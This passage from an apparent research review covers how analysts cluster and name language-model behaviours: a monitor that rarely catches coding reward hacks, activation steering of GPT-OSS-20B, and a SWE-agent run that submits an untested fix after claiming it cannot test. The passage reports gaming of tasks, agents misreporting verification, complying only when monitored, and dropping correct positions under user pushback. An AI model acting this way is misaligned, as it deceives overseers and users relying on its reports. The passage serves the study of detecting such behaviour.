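In programming, a monitor that looked for hacks by reading each response had an F1 score of about 10%, compared with about 80% for the gradient clusters. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the hacks and raises few false alarms. The monitor was Qwen2.5-32B, an older and smaller model than GPT-5.3, so a stronger model might have caught more hacks.

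### Naming a model's internal states

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, clustered a language model's activations and tested some of the clusters' names by steering the model. They recorded activations from a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B as it solved maths problems. At each word or piece of a word, an encoder compressed the activations so far into a state of 128 numbers, and a second network learned to predict the next state from the current one. They used k-means to sort the states into 64 clusters, then merged these into 12 groups. GPT-5.4 named each cluster and group based on passages that GPT-OSS-20B wrote while in it.

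They steered the model by adjusting its activations to move its state towards or away from a cluster's centre. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the unsteered model added them one by one. Steering it towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval" made it use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead, as the name implies.

Steering the model away from a cluster named "factor exponent bookkeeping" had the same effect, because the model had been in that cluster while adding the numbers. Being in the cluster clearly affected the model's method, but the name was too narrow, since adding the numbers from 1 to 11 involves neither factors nor exponents. Merging clusters can also make names less accurate. For example, "known formula retrieval" belongs to a group whose name refers to resolving ambiguity.

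In a larger test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered the model towards a cluster for resolving ambiguity on 33 new prompts. The expected behaviour appeared on 30 of them, compared with 20 when they steered with features from a sparse autoencoder. To judge this result, we also need to know how often the behaviour appears without steering and after a random push of the same size. Steering failed when they asked the model to add the numbers from 1 to 61. The model still used the formula when they pushed it towards adding the numbers one by one.

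A further difficulty with this kind of test is that the behaviour is itself text. A model pushed towards "resolving ambiguity" might write "Wait, does the question mean...?" and then carry on as before. Testing it on questions with two possible readings, each with its own answer, would show whether the stated doubt affects the model's answer.

The same study predicts two behaviours early in a response: giving up a correct position when a user objects, and complying with a training objective only when the model believes someone is monitoring it. These predictions use the 128 numbers rather than the names, so they are not evidence that the names are right. The best results came from an encoder trained on labelled examples of the behaviour.

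### When the agent supplies the name

Suppose a coding agent writes "I'll make sure the fix works" and then submits its code without running anything. The summary of the run will probably mention checking, so its embedding will be close to those of other runs that mention it. The naming model may then call the cluster "verifies before submitting", and a second model that reads the same sentences will agree that the name fits. High agreement between raters doesn't show that the name is faithful, because even if they all read the text correctly, they are relying on the agent's account of itself.

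Any method that uses the agent's reasoning carries this risk, including the one Zhao and colleagues used. Dar embeds the raw steps instead of a summary, but the risk remains because those steps include the agent's messages.

A label can depend on whether the agent's own account is true, as in a run analysed by Gao and colleagues. SWE-agent, a system for fixing software, was working on a bug in the web framework Django. It wrote that testing the change would be prudent but that it could not run a Django server, and it submitted the change anyway. The change did not fix the bug. Gao and colleagues call this pattern "submit anyway, without verifying", which is a good name because it describes something the agent failed to do. But one of the labels behind the pattern, "recognize knowledge boundary", is accurate only if the agent had no way to test, as it claimed.

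In 32 other public runs, the pattern appeared in 4 of the 16 that failed and 1 of the 16 that succeeded. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time, so a larger sample is needed to tell whether the two are linked.

One could test the agent's excuse by giving it an easy way to check its work. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a study of 18,240 trajectories from agents working on problems in astrophysics and genomics. Asking the agents to verify their answers had little effect on how they did so, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. A label like "careless" may therefore describe the harness as much as the model. Wiedmann and colleagues also found that in 42% of the configurations they tried, repeating a run with identical settings could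 change whether the agent finished. A difference in behaviour between single runs of two agents is therefore weak evidence that the agents themselves differ.

As a precaution, an analyst can hide the agent's reasoning and messages from the models that summarise the runs and name the clusters, and show them only its commands, the results and the changes to its files. The analyst can also cluster the runs twice, once by reasoning and once by actions, and compare the groupings with the adjusted Rand index. A low score would mean that runs with similar explanations often involve different actions. Actions alone don't reveal the agent's reasons, though, because an agent can run a test and ignore the result.

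To find out whether the result matters, a researcher needs an intervention like the hint test. Suppose a cluster named "verifies before submitting" contains 200 runs (the numbers are invented). The agent writes about checking in all of them, but in 70 it never runs a test. The researcher restores each of the other 130 runs to the moment before the test and swaps in a version of the test that fails. The agent then revises its work in 90 of them. When the researcher restores the same runs but leaves the test unchanged, the agent revises its work in 10. The test result therefore affects the decision to submit in roughly 80 of the 200 runs.
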